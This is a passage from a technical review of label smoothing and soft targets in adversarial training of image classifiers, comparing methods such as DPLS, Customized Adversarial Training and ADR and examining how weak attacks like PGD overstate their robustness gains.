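Smoothing did slightly better on standard accuracy, at least with TRADES, where standard accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons. The largest rise was on CIFAR-100, from 60.78% to 62.43%, while A³ accuracy there fell by 0.22 points. This pattern fits the TRADES loss, which applies the smoothed target only to clean images.

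### PGD overstates the gain

Lee and colleagues also tested every network with ordinary PGD. Smoothing raised accuracy in nine of the twelve comparisons under PGD, compared with six under A³. In all twelve, smoothing changed accuracy more favourably under PGD than under A³, typically by about 0.3 points.

If PGD were equally effective against smoothed and one-hot networks, these differences should go in both directions. A bias of 0.3 points would matter little for a method that gained five points, but uniform smoothing rarely gains more than one. A researcher who relied on PGD could therefore report a small, fairly consistent benefit that would not appear under a stronger attack.

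The most extreme case is SVHN, where adding smoothing to PGD training raised accuracy under the PGD attack from 52.88% to 66.20%, a gain of 13.3 points. Under A³, the gain was only 3.2 points. Lee and colleagues noted that this looks like gradient masking. When they ran their own method on SVHN, they kept the softened labels out of the attack to reduce the masking.

Smoothing caused only part of the gap between PGD and A³ accuracy on SVHN. The one-hot network was already 17.7 points more accurate under PGD than under A³, compared with 4.6 points on CIFAR-10, so PGD was a poor test of that network even before smoothing widened the gap to 27.8 points. The remaining gain of 3.2 points may be real, but it is best treated as provisional, because A³ can also miss harmful perturbations and because smoothing lowered A³ accuracy by 1.1 points with TRADES, where the two attacks agreed better on SVHN.

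### Does the effect change with the budget?

Lee and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results at three perturbation budgets, which allows a limited check on whether smoothing does worse as perturbations grow. Averaged over the two training methods, smoothing changed A³ accuracy by −0.12 points at 2/255, −0.12 at 4/255 and +0.07 at 8/255. These results show no sign that smoothing does worse at larger budgets, but the differences are too small, and the runs too few, to support a trend in the other direction.

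None of the comparisons isolates the effect of uniform smoothing at larger budgets, such as 12/255 or 16/255, in either training or testing. Gowal and colleagues trained TRADES networks with budgets of 8.8/255 and 9.6/255, but they used one-hot targets to study the budget itself and tested the networks at 8/255. The claim that uniform smoothing fails against larger perturbations is therefore a prediction from theory, with little direct evidence for or against it.

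Training against several kinds of perturbation at once is another demanding setting. In *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks against three attacks, each with a different limit. The limits were 0.03 on the largest change in any pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), 0.5 on the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation and 12 on the sum of the absolute changes. Their main comparisons are between ways of combining the three attacks, not between smoothed and one-hot targets.

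Repeated runs by Xiao and colleagues show how hard it would be to detect a small effect in their setting. They trained five networks with each method on CIFAR-10 and counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all three attacks. The standard deviation of robust accuracy across runs ranged from 0.23 points for the most consistent method to 1.89 for one that picks an attack at random at each step. With the latter, a single pair of runs could not distinguish a half-point gain from smoothing from the normal variation between runs.

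Testing the prediction directly on CIFAR-10 would take a manageable amount of compute. One would train networks with and without smoothing at perturbation budgets of, say, 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels, use one-hot labels in the attack throughout, and evaluate every network with AutoAttack. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.24 points, about four networks per setting would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point. Detecting 0.2 points would take about 23. Results may well vary more at high budgets, which would mean training more networks.

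A researcher running this test would also need to tune α separately at each perturbation budget. Larger perturbations should make images more ambiguous, so the right amount of smoothing may increase with the budget. If the researcher kept α at 0.1 and found no benefit at 16/255, the cause could be too little smoothing rather than spreading it evenly across the wrong classes.

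## Does it help to smooth some examples more than others?

Smoothing hard examples more than easy ones has improved robustness much more consistently than smoothing all examples equally. The best evidence comes from difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), a method by Lee and colleagues. DPLS raised robust accuracy in all twelve comparisons, whereas the baseline, ordinary label smoothing, lowered it as often as it raised it. DPLS did this even though it still divides the smoothing equally among the wrong classes.

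### Smoothing in proportion to difficulty

Lee and colleagues first tested where smoothing helps by applying a smoothing strength of 0.1 to only part of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose when they smoothed the hardest images and fell when they smoothed the easy ones. When every image is smoothed by the same amount, the gain and the loss may therefore roughly cancel.

DPLS measures difficulty during training. For the first 90 of 110 passes, the network trains on adversarial examples with one-hot targets. The training code also records whether the network misclassifies each unperturbed image, counting 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. After pass 90, it rescales each image's total so that the easiest image has a difficulty $d_i$ of 0 and the hardest has a difficulty of 1. For the remaining passes, image $i$ gets the smoothing strength

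$$s_i = s_{\max}\,d_i,$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the strength for the hardest image.

On CIFAR-10, $s_{\max}$ is 0.5. The easiest image keeps its one-hot target, while the hardest gets 0.5 on its label and about 0.056 on each wrong class. An image of difficulty 0.5 gets 0.75 on its label and about 0.028 on each wrong class. Most images are fairly easy, so the average smoothing strength is about 0.1.

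The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under A³, and the gains are in percentage points. "Fixed" means ordinary label smoothing, which applies the same strength to every image.

| Dataset and budget | PGD training with DPLS | Gain over one-hot | Gain over fixed | TRADES with DPLS | Gain over one-hot | Gain over fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.03 | 2.23 | 2.04 | 55.19 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
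| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 29.33 | 1.97 | 1.66 | 29.68 | 1.63 | 1.85 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 42.01 | 6.81 | 3.57 | 49.05 | 1.59 | 2.68 |
| STL-10, 8/255 | 34.75 | 1.63 | 2.70 | 36.06 | 2.90 | 2.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 74.01 | 2.05 | 2.46 | 74.47 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 84.51 | 1.47 | 1.38 | 84.79 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

With PGD training at 8/255, for example, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 51.80% with one-hot targets, 51.99% with fixed smoothing and 54.03% with DPLS. Single runs can easily differ by a few tenths of a point, but it is unlikely that all 24 gains would be positive by chance, and most exceed one point.

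DPLS and fixed smoothing both divide probability equally among the wrong classes, so equal division can't explain the difference between their results. Smoothing every example by the same amount is therefore one reason why ordinary label smoothing does so little for robustness. Equal division may also be harmful, but this comparison can't test that because both methods use it.

With PGD training, DPLS and fixed smoothing had almost the same average strength on CIFAR-10 (0.103 and 0.100), but DPLS used more smoothing on CIFAR-100 (0.138 against 0.100). On SVHN, it used less (0.060 against 0.100). The total amount of smoothing seems to matter less than which images get it. On CIFAR-10, DPLS with an average strength of only 0.02 reached 52.37%, slightly more than fixed smoothing at 0.1. A poor choice of strength for the baseline doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since Pang and colleagues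 tried several smoothing factors and never gained more than 0.81 points under AutoAttack.

The gain over one-hot targets increased with the perturbation budget. Averaged over the two training methods, it was about 1.0 point at 2/255, 1.5 at 4/255 and 1.7 at 8/255. One would expect this if larger perturbations make hard examples more damaging. However, networks also make more errors at larger budgets, and the share of errors that DPLS removed did not increase. With PGD training, it fell from 8.7% at 2/255 to 7.3% at 4/255 and 4.6% at 8/255. Lee and colleagues did not test larger budgets.

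### Checks on the size of the gain

On CIFAR-10, the gain from DPLS does not depend on using a weak attack. With PGD training, DPLS gained 2.0 points under the PGD attack, 2.2 under A³, 2.1 under Ma and colleagues' attack for imbalanced gradients, and 1.0 under the gradient-free RayS attack.

The SVHN results are less convincing because the gradient masking described earlier also affects DPLS. Lee and colleagues' PGD-trained DPLS network had 76.53% accuracy under the PGD attack but only 42.01% under A³. In addition, its training attack used one-hot targets, so DPLS and fixed smoothing may have differed in more than the amount of smoothing.

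The benefit also seems to be in peak robustness, so it would remain even with early stopping. Lee and colleagues report a final accuracy of 46.07% for a PGD-trained network with one-hot targets, so the baseline of 51.80% probably comes from the best checkpoint, before most of the damage from robust overfitting.

The choice of difficulty measure makes some difference. Lee and colleagues chose to count mistakes because that worked best, so their main result may slightly overstate the benefit. Using the average cross-entropy loss gave 52.73% on CIFAR-10 with PGD training. Using a published score, based on how often ordinarily trained networks correctly classify an image they have not trained on, gave 52.90%. Both still beat one-hot targets by about a percentage point.

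In a longer comparison of 200 passes, DPLS reached 53.98% under A³. Self-adaptive training and temporal ensembling, which take soft targets from the network's own earlier predictions, reached 52.94% and 52.84%. Both can vary how much they smooth each example and how they divide the smoothing among the wrong classes. That flexibility gave them no advantage here, though the methods also differ in other ways.

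### What the theorem supports

Lee and colleagues support DPLS with a theorem about a linear classifier with two classes. Each input has a robust feature, many weak features that an attack can reverse, and a memorisation feature, which looks robust on the training data but is weak on new data. Let $a_i$ be the strength of the robust feature in example $i$ and $g_i$ the strength of its memorisation feature, both between 0 and 1. Harder examples have a smaller $a_i$ and a larger $g_i$.

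Under these assumptions, adversarial training ignores the weak features. The proof then looks for smoothing strengths that make the classifier rely on the robust feature and not on memorisation. It does this by comparing the weights on the two features. After correcting a sign slip in the printed proof, and leaving out constant factors, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_i (1-2s_i)(a_i-g_i), \qquad 0\le s_i\le \tfrac12 .$$

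The sum is linear in each $s_i$, so its maximum is at one end of the range. The theorem's claim that the best probability for the label is proportional to $a_i$ therefore doesn't follow. The best strength is 0 for an example with $a_i>g_i$ and 1/2 for one with $a_i<g_i$. With two classes, a strength of 1/2 gives both classes the same probability, so the label has no influence.

In the theoretical model, it helps to smooth hard examples more, but the best choice is to leave the easier examples unchanged and effectively discard the rest. Experiments support the gradual rule better than the theorem does. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, removing the hardest tenth of the images gave 52.56% accuracy under A³, which was better than one-hot training but worse than DPLS. The theorem also covers only two classes, so it doesn't show how to divide the smoothing among the incorrect classes when there are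 more.

### Softer targets or less weight?

Smoothing a hard example's label weakens the pull towards that label and limits how confident the network should become. Multiplying the one-hot loss by a small weight only weakens the pull, because a one-hot target still pushes the network towards certainty.

Lee and colleagues tested reweighting alone, reducing each example's weight according to the same difficulty scores but keeping one-hot targets. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, reweighting reached 53.20% accuracy under A³, a gain of 1.40 points compared with 2.23 for DPLS. Softening the targets added the other 0.83 points and avoided some loss of standard accuracy, which was 87.13% with DPLS and 86.10% with reweighting.

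The gap was smaller with TRADES, where reweighting reached 54.88% and DPLS 55.19%, though reweighting changed the term for stability under attack while DPLS changed the target for clean images. Much of the benefit of DPLS seems to come from limiting the influence of hard examples, which can also be done without softer targets.

### Smoothing by the perturbation an example tolerates

Customized Adversarial Training (*CAT*; Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) also varies the smoothing between examples, but in nearly the opposite direction. It gives each training example its own perturbation budget $\varepsilon_i$, which starts at zero. Each time the example comes up, PGD attacks it with a slightly larger budget. If the attack fails, the example keeps the larger budget, up to a maximum of 8/255; otherwise, its budget stays the same.

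The smoothing factor is $\alpha_i=c\,\varepsilon_i$. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $c=10$, an example at the maximum budget has an $\alpha_i$ of about 0.31. A hard example, one that the network cannot yet defend, has a budget close to zero, so it gets a weak attack and an almost one-hot target. DPLS instead attacks every example at full strength and smooths the hard ones most.

Cheng and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a two-class network should predict equal probabilities for an input that an attack has moved to the decision boundary. But if $\varepsilon_i$ is the largest perturbation that an example can tolerate, every example is near the boundary when perturbed by its own $\varepsilon_i$. The argument then supports heavy smoothing for all examples, not more smoothing for those with larger $\varepsilon_i$.

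The method replaces the uniform distribution with a random one, drawn so that every possible set of class probabilities is equally likely. The wrong classes therefore get unequal shares of the smoothing in any single target. In a later version, published in 2022, Cheng and colleagues explain that giving all the other classes the same probability may not make sense. Random draws do not solve this problem, because they contain no information about which classes resemble the image. Their average over many draws is the uniform distribution, and cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss for a given prediction is the same as with ordinary label smoothing.

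The reported gains are large. In the 2020 version, a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 kept 73.38% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 52.68% for ordinary adversarial training. Its standard accuracy was also higher, 93.48% against 87.30%. The C&W attack, which uses a margin loss, reduced the network's accuracy further, to 61.88%.

The 2022 version shows a larger gap between attacks. It compares VGG-16 networks, an older design, on CIFAR-10. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

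| Attack at 8/255 | Adversarial training | TRADES | Customized Adversarial Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.32 | 84.85 | 85.44 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 36.36 | 38.81 | 75.54 |
| C&W, 100 steps | 37.89 | 39.49 | 51.81 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, 20 restarts | 36.12 | 37.95 | 75.17 |
| C&W, 1,000 steps, 20 restarts | 36.80 | 38.94 | 50.08 |

The last two rows differ by 25 points for Customized Adversarial Training but by only about one point for the other methods. Thousands of extra PGD steps hardly changed its accuracy under PGD, so the gap isn't due to too few steps. PGD with cross-entropy evidently misses many perturbations that the margin loss can find, much as it did with the smoothed networks in earlier sections. The method's true robust accuracy is at most 50.08%, and other attacks might lower this bound.

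The training procedure could encourage this. Its attack maximises the loss for the softened target, which can produce a perturbation that makes a correct prediction more secure. The algorithm treats any failed attack as a sign that the example tolerates a larger perturbation, and then smooths its label more. In the 2022 version, a successful attack also resets the example's budget to zero, so vulnerable examples return to very weak perturbations.

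Cheng and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately and together under PGD. Accuracy on VGG-16 was 36.63% for adversarial training alone, 43.0% with softened targets, 38.59% with individual budgets and 75.54% with both. They conclude that the gain comes from combining the two. That holds for PGD accuracy, but they did not repeat the comparison with C&W, so these results don't show which part improves real robustness.

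They also attacked the networks with perturbations computed on ordinary networks. The wide network kept 88.66% accuracy, compared with 85.84% for adversarial training, but Fu and colleagues' smoothed network fell below 10% in a similar test. The wide network's result suggests some real robustness, but it doesn't show how much, because transferred perturbations do little harm to most adversarially trained networks.

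Neither version reports results under AutoAttack, and evidence from related methods is discouraging. MMA, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a special case of their method, also uses individual budgets but doesn't soften the targets. Croce and Hein found that AutoAttack reduced MMA's accuracy from the reported 47.18% to 41.44%. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) compares several methods, including MMA, that treat examples differently according to importance. Almost all beat ordinary adversarial training under PGD but did worse under the strongest attack. Until someone tests Customized Adversarial Training under AutoAttack, its reported 73% is not good evidence for smoothing tolerant examples more.

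### A uniform target for rejecting attacks

The right amount of smoothing also depends on what the network should do with an attacked image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train a network to become uncertain under attack, so that a system can reject the input instead of trying to classify it. In their method, the size of the perturbation $\delta$ sets the smoothing factor:

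$$\alpha(\delta)=1-\Big(1-\min\big(1,\ \|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

A clean image has $\alpha=0$ and a one-hot target. At the full perturbation budget, $\alpha$ is 1 and the target is uniform, so it contains no information about the label. The exponent $\rho$ controls how quickly the target changes in between. With $\rho=2$, for example, a perturbation of half the budget gives an $\alpha$ of 0.75. The wrong classes always have equal probability.

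A uniform target suits this aim because the system rejects any prediction whose highest probability falls below a threshold. With ten classes, the highest probability is at least 0.1, and it equals 0.1 only when all classes are equally likely. A target that gave "dog" more probability than "truck" might better describe an attacked image of a cat, but the ranking of wrong classes doesn't matter if the prediction is rejected, and the higher confidence in "dog" would make the image harder to reject.

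The training attack maximises the model's confidence in any incorrect class, because a wrong prediction with low confidence would fall below the threshold.

This also explains why smoothing can help with rejection here, even though it made selective classification worse in ordinary training. Xia and colleagues found that smoothing all examples equally reduces confidence too little on the predictions most likely to be wrong. Stutz and colleagues smooth only the perturbed images, which trains the network to give clean and perturbed images different levels of confidence.

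They intend the low confidence to extend to perturbations larger than the training budget, so that the system rejects those too. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), which builds on the method, describes rejection of such inputs as reliable. For this purpose, stronger perturbations should have more uniform targets.

That does not justify using the same target when the network must name the correct class. Ordinary robust accuracy does not count a rejection as correct, and when the probabilities are nearly uniform, only small differences between them determine the answer. Cheng and colleagues also consider results from systems that can reject inputs not directly comparable with results from systems that can't. A fair test of a rejecting system must also count the clean images it rejects.

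### Smoothing for calibration and for fairness

AR-AdaLS (2021), short for adversarial-robustness-based adaptive label smoothing, is designed to improve calibration, not robustness. Networks tend to be poorly calibrated on inputs whose predicted class a small perturbation can change, so AR-AdaLS smooths the targets of these easily attacked examples more. It still divides the smoothing equally among the wrong classes. Like DPLS, it smooths harder examples more, but it measures difficulty by vulnerability to attack instead of mistakes on clean images.

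Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (2025) varies the amount of smoothing by class. It tries to narrow the gap in robustness between classes, which is often large in adversarially trained networks. A student network learns from a teacher's probabilities, and each class has its own temperature, which controls how soft those probabilities are. The method gives sharper targets to classes on which the student makes more errors and softer targets to easier classes. The teacher's probabilities also spread the smoothing unevenly across the wrong classes.

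This seems to conflict with DPLS, which softens hard examples most. Lee and colleagues found that DPLS improved accuracy on both easy and hard classes. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under A³ from 67.62% to 68.66% on the five easier classes and from 35.98% to 39.44% on the five harder ones, which include cats, dogs and birds. A hard class contains many images that are not especially hard, and DPLS leaves their targets sharper than those of the hardest images. Softening a few images within a class can therefore have a different effect from softening the whole class.

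## Does it help to learn which wrong classes should get the probability?

Soft targets taken from a trained network have raised peak robust accuracy by one or two percentage points, more than uniform smoothing usually does. It is unclear whether this gain comes from dividing probability better among the wrong classes, because these methods also smooth some images more than others, and several use weight averaging, which improves robustness even with one-hot targets.

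### How self-distillation builds a target

Wu and colleagues' Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR) takes its targets from an averaged copy of the network being trained, so it needs no separate teacher.

After each update, every weight in the copy becomes 99.5% of its old value plus 0.5% of the current network's value. The copy then classifies the clean image. ADR divides the copy's logits by a temperature $\tau$ and applies a softmax to get a distribution $P$. With $\tau=2$, for example, a logit margin of 3 shrinks to 1.5. The copy's predictions are unreliable early in training, so ADR starts with a higher temperature, which keeps $P$ closer to uniform. On CIFAR-10, $\tau$ falls from 2.5 to 2.

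ADR next mixes $P$ with the one-hot target:

$$\text{target}_i=\lambda_i P+(1-\lambda_i)\,\text{one-hot}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 as the copy improves. However, the copy sometimes prefers a wrong class, and with a large $\lambda$ that class could end up on top in the target. ADR therefore reduces the weight for such images. Let $g$ be the copy's probability for its favourite class minus its probability for the labelled class, so $g=0$ when the copy is right. The weight for image $i$ is

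$$\lambda_i=\max(0,\ \lambda-g).$$

For any $\lambda$ below 1, the labelled class always has the highest probability in the target. If $\lambda_i$ is above zero, its target probability exceeds that of the copy's most likely wrong class by $1-\lambda_i(1+g)$, which equals $(1-\lambda)(1+g)+g^2$ and is therefore positive. If $\lambda_i$ is zero, the target is one-hot.

The table works through two invented cat photographs with $\lambda=0.95$.

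| Photograph | Copy's probabilities: cat, dog, each other class | $\lambda_i$ | Target: cat, dog, each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90, 0.06, 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.905, 0.057, 0.005 |
| Ambiguous | 0.30, 0.50, 0.025 | 0.75 | 0.475, 0.375, 0.019 |

Without the correction, the ambiguous photograph would get 0.335 for "cat" and 0.475 for "dog". With the correction, the two targets still differ both in the total probability they give the wrong classes (0.095 and 0.525) and in how they divide it among those classes. Any gain from ADR could come from either difference.

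ADR can leave the target for a difficult image unsmoothed. If the copy gives a cat image probabilities of 0.97 for "dog" and 0.01 for "cat", the weight falls to zero and the target becomes one-hot. Difficulty-proportional smoothing would instead smooth the target heavily if the network consistently got the image wrong.

In ADR, Wu and colleagues use one target for an image and all its perturbed versions, because they found that the outputs of robust networks change little under attack, even when the attack succeeds. The target therefore doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation, though one might want it to if the attack itself makes the original label less accurate.

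### Gains at the peak and at the end

Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack. They chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy under ten-step PGD. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset and training | Best, one-hot | Best, ADR | Last, one-hot | Last, ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 48.81 | 50.38 | 43.19 | 47.18 |
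| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10 | 51.02 | 48.17 | 50.40 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 24.95 | 26.87 | 19.66 | 24.23 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.71 | 26.42 | 23.78 | 25.15 |
| TinyImageNet, PGD | 18.06 | 19.46 | 15.86 | 18.83 |
| TinyImageNet, TRADES | 17.35 | 19.17 | 16.40 | 18.86 |

On CIFAR-10, ADR improved PGD results by 3.99 points at the end of training but only 1.57 at the peak. The peak gain is still about twice the 0.73 points that Pang and colleagues got at best from uniform smoothing with the same type of network.

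The improvement is too consistent to be due to chance. In five runs on CIFAR-10, average accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 52.60% to 54.91%, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.13. This 2.31-point gain is larger than the gain under AutoAttack, so PGD again seems to overstate the benefit of softer targets.

### How much comes from averaged weights

ADR maintains a copy of the network with averaged weights, which a researcher could use as the final classifier. Averaging also helps networks trained on one-hot targets, so a fair test of ADR's targets should use averaged weights with both kinds of target. Wu and colleagues report these results for PGD training, and the last column gives the gain from ADR in this comparison.

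| Dataset and network | One-hot | One-hot, averaged | ADR | ADR, averaged | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.81 | 49.93 | 50.38 | 50.85 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.95 | 26.27 | 26.87 | 27.51 | 1.24 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.06 | 19.30 | 19.46 | 20.23 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.12 | 53.97 | 53.25 | 54.10 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 28.45 | 30.22 | 29.35 | 30.46 | 0.24 |
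| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-34-10 | 20.76 | 22.77 | 21.85 | 23.01 | 0.24 |

For ResNet-18, the soft targets still add about a point. For the larger network, they add at most a quarter of a point, which is within the usual variation between single runs. On that network, weight averaging with one-hot targets also does better than ADR without averaging. Wu and colleagues reused the ResNet-18 settings for the larger network, so better tuning might increase the gain there.

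ADR's benefit on CIFAR-10 shrinks similarly with TRADES. ADR added 0.18 points to the accuracy of a network with averaged weights, but lowered accuracy from 51.25% to 50.59% when training also used adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights. Wu and colleagues suggest that TRADES already provides soft targets, because it compares the network's prediction on the attacked image with its prediction on the clean one.

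### Uniform smoothing as a limiting case

As the temperature grows, $P$ approaches the uniform distribution and $g$ approaches zero, so in the limit the target is ordinary label smoothing with $\alpha=\lambda$. Wu and colleagues used this to compare the two methods directly. They trained networks with various fixed values of $\tau$ and $\lambda$, and included label smoothing as the case of infinite temperature.

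Clean accuracy was highest with a small $\lambda$ and a temperature of 3. For robustness, the paper recommends a moderately large $\lambda$ with a suitable temperature, so that the targets keep enough information about how classes are related. Changing both values gradually during training also helped.

However, raising the temperature while keeping $\lambda$ fixed evens out the wrong classes but also changes how much probability the label gets. At $\lambda=0.95$, the clear cat photograph keeps 0.905 on its label under ADR but only 0.145 under the uniform limit. Such heavy smoothing could do harm however the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. A search over $\lambda$ can find a better amount for uniform smoothing, but every image would still get the same amount, unlike under ADR. The comparison therefore tests ADR's targets as a whole and can't isolate the effect of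 the wrong-class distribution.

### Soft targets from other sources

In adversarial distillation, a student network trains on the output probabilities of a robust teacher. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) argued that an ordinary teacher would estimate class probabilities poorly on attacked images and that an adversarially trained one might do better. Students of robust teachers inherited some robustness, and distilling with adversarial examples increased it. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reported that mixing the original labels with a teacher's outputs on adversarial examples is enough to improve a robust student.

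Tianlong Chen and colleagues (2021) combined distillation with weight averaging. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* cites their work as raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. Much of this gain probably comes from preventing the decline in robust accuracy late in training, since one-hot training peaked at almost 49% in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Weight averaging probably accounts for some of the rest.

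Dong, Liu and Shang (2022) corrected the labels with a robust network trained in advance. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, this method reached 26.36% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and three methods that distil from a teacher reached between 25.65% and 26.70%. ADR reached 28.50% in the same comparison, but that version also used weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation. ADR alone reached 26.87%, while weight averaging plus weight perturbation with one-hot targets reached 27.36%. The learned targets thus gave similar results despite coming from different sources, and training techniques that don't change the targets did at least as well.

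Self-guided label refinement, the method in *Soften to Defend*, also takes soft targets from the network's own predictions, without an external teacher. Virtual smoothing labels, proposed in 2025, give probability to added classes rather than to the real wrong classes. This lowers the probability of the labelled class without treating the image as similar to any particular wrong class. If that is why the method works, the benefit comes from softer targets and not from knowing which real classes are similar.

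Some non-uniform targets don't estimate which wrong classes an image resembles. *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, an early method with a non-uniform target, changes the label to raise the loss. Like the "adversarial" smoothing of Goibert and Dohmatob, this favours wrong classes to which the network assigns low probability. Such a target might still make training harder in a useful way.

### Features that classes share

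*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* suggests why information about similar classes could help. A cross-class feature is shared by several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the "truck" logit. With a one-hot target, any probability on "truck" adds to the loss, especially under attack.

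According to the paper, the network first learns shared features because they help reduce a large loss. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that belong to only one class. It then loses useful information and becomes less robust on new images. A target that gives "truck" some probability would weaken the pressure to stop using wheels as a feature.

To measure this, the paper uses the last layer, which computes each logit as a sum of contributions from internal features. For attacked test images, it records each feature's contribution to the correct logit, averages these contributions within each class, and calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of classes. The sum of the positive similarities is called class attribution similarity (CAS). With ten classes, CAS can't exceed 90, because there are 45 pairs and each counts twice.

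The table gives results for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at three budgets.

| Training budget | CAS, best checkpoint | CAS, last | Robust accuracy, best (%) | Robust accuracy, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

At every budget, CAS and robust accuracy fall together after the peak. When the network instead learned from a teacher, CAS hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints. The paper shows an image of a car that only the best checkpoint classifies correctly under attack. That checkpoint relies on the whole car, including the wheels, while the last one relies mainly on the roof.

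These observations fit the explanation but don't establish the cause. Memorising one-hot targets may make a network separate the classes more sharply, so the fall in CAS could be a symptom of overfitting. The distillation experiment also doesn't test whether uniform smoothing would keep CAS just as stable.

The results for strong perturbations, at 12/255 and 16/255, don't test soft targets. The late decline in accuracy is smaller at these strengths, so soft targets would have less decline to prevent. But the networks also learn fewer shared features. If soft targets helped them learn those features, peak accuracy could still rise.

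### What the theory of shared features assumes

The paper supports its explanation with a linear model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. A feature that is present has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model gives weight $w_1$ to the features of single classes and $w_2$ to shared ones. If $c$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, adversarial training with one-hot targets gives

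$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{c},\qquad w_2=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\mu-2\varepsilon-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{c}\right).$$

The loss compares the correct class with whichever wrong class has the higher logit. Each wrong class has one of the shared features, and the larger of two random values exceeds their mean by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average. This raises the loss from using shared features, so the model drops them at a smaller budget than it drops the others. The paper also proves that increasing $w_2$ up to $w_1$ makes the correct class more likely to beat any given wrong class under attack.

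The proof uses uniform label smoothing instead of distillation to produce soft targets. Each class in the model shares features equally with the other two, so a learned target would also be uniform on average. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a learned distribution over the wrong classes.

The loss used in the proof has another flaw. With smoothing strength $s$, it multiplies the one-hot loss by $1-s$ and subtracts $s$ times the average wrong logit. Adding the same positive number to every logit therefore lowers the loss, although it would leave a softmax classifier's probabilities unchanged. Shared features raise all three logits in this model, so part of their apparent benefit comes from this flaw.

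The result reverses if we measure the wrong logits relative to the correct one, as label smoothing does in a softmax classifier, and keep the rest of the calculation the same. For example, with $\mu=1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $s=0.1$, one-hot training drops shared features at a budget of 0.359. The paper's smoothed loss raises this threshold to 0.415, but the corrected version lowers it to 0.341. Soft targets may still preserve shared features in real networks, but this theorem is weak evidence that they do.

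### When robust teachers give harmful targets

Learned targets can also make a student less robust. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that some of the most robust teachers produce students that do worse than networks trained by TRADES without a teacher. The results showed no consistent trend by teacher architecture, so the common explanation that the teacher is too large for the student to imitate can't fully account for this.

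Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the failures to images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. For each of several network designs, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They tested every network at its peak under a PGD attack, and counted an image as learnable if all 60 networks classified it correctly and unlearnable if none did. For ResNet-18, 21,899 of the 50,000 training images were learnable and 5,217 were unlearnable. For the larger WideResNet-34-10, only 1,559 were unlearnable, so whether an image is learnable depends on the network design as well as the image.

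Their theory has two classes and two robust features, and every image also contains random noise. The student can use only the first feature, and the unlearnable images contain only the second. Suppose the student therefore gives each class a probability of 0.5 on an unlearnable image. If the teacher also gives each class 0.5, the student already matches its target and the gradient of the loss is zero. If the teacher can use the second feature, it gives the correct class a probability close to 1, and the student can reduce its loss only by memorising the noise in that image.

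Lee and Chung prove that, with high probability, students of both teachers learn the useful feature. The uncertain teacher's student reaches a robust test error near zero, while the confident teacher's student has an error of at least about 50%, because an attacker can use the noise it memorised to overpower the useful feature, even on images whose class it would otherwise recognise. The proof assumes that the input is very high-dimensional, that only a small share of images are unlearnable, and that the student cannot use the second feature. It shows how a robust teacher can do harm but doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

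The experimental results on real images match the theory. Lee and Chung compared two public teachers, using five distillation methods with each. Entropy here means how spread out a teacher's probabilities are on attacked versions of the unlearnable images.

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Teacher's entropy | Students' final AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Students' decline from peak (points) |
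|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10 | 0.059 | 40.68 | 7.23 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 57.71 | 1.882 | 50.59 | 0.53 |

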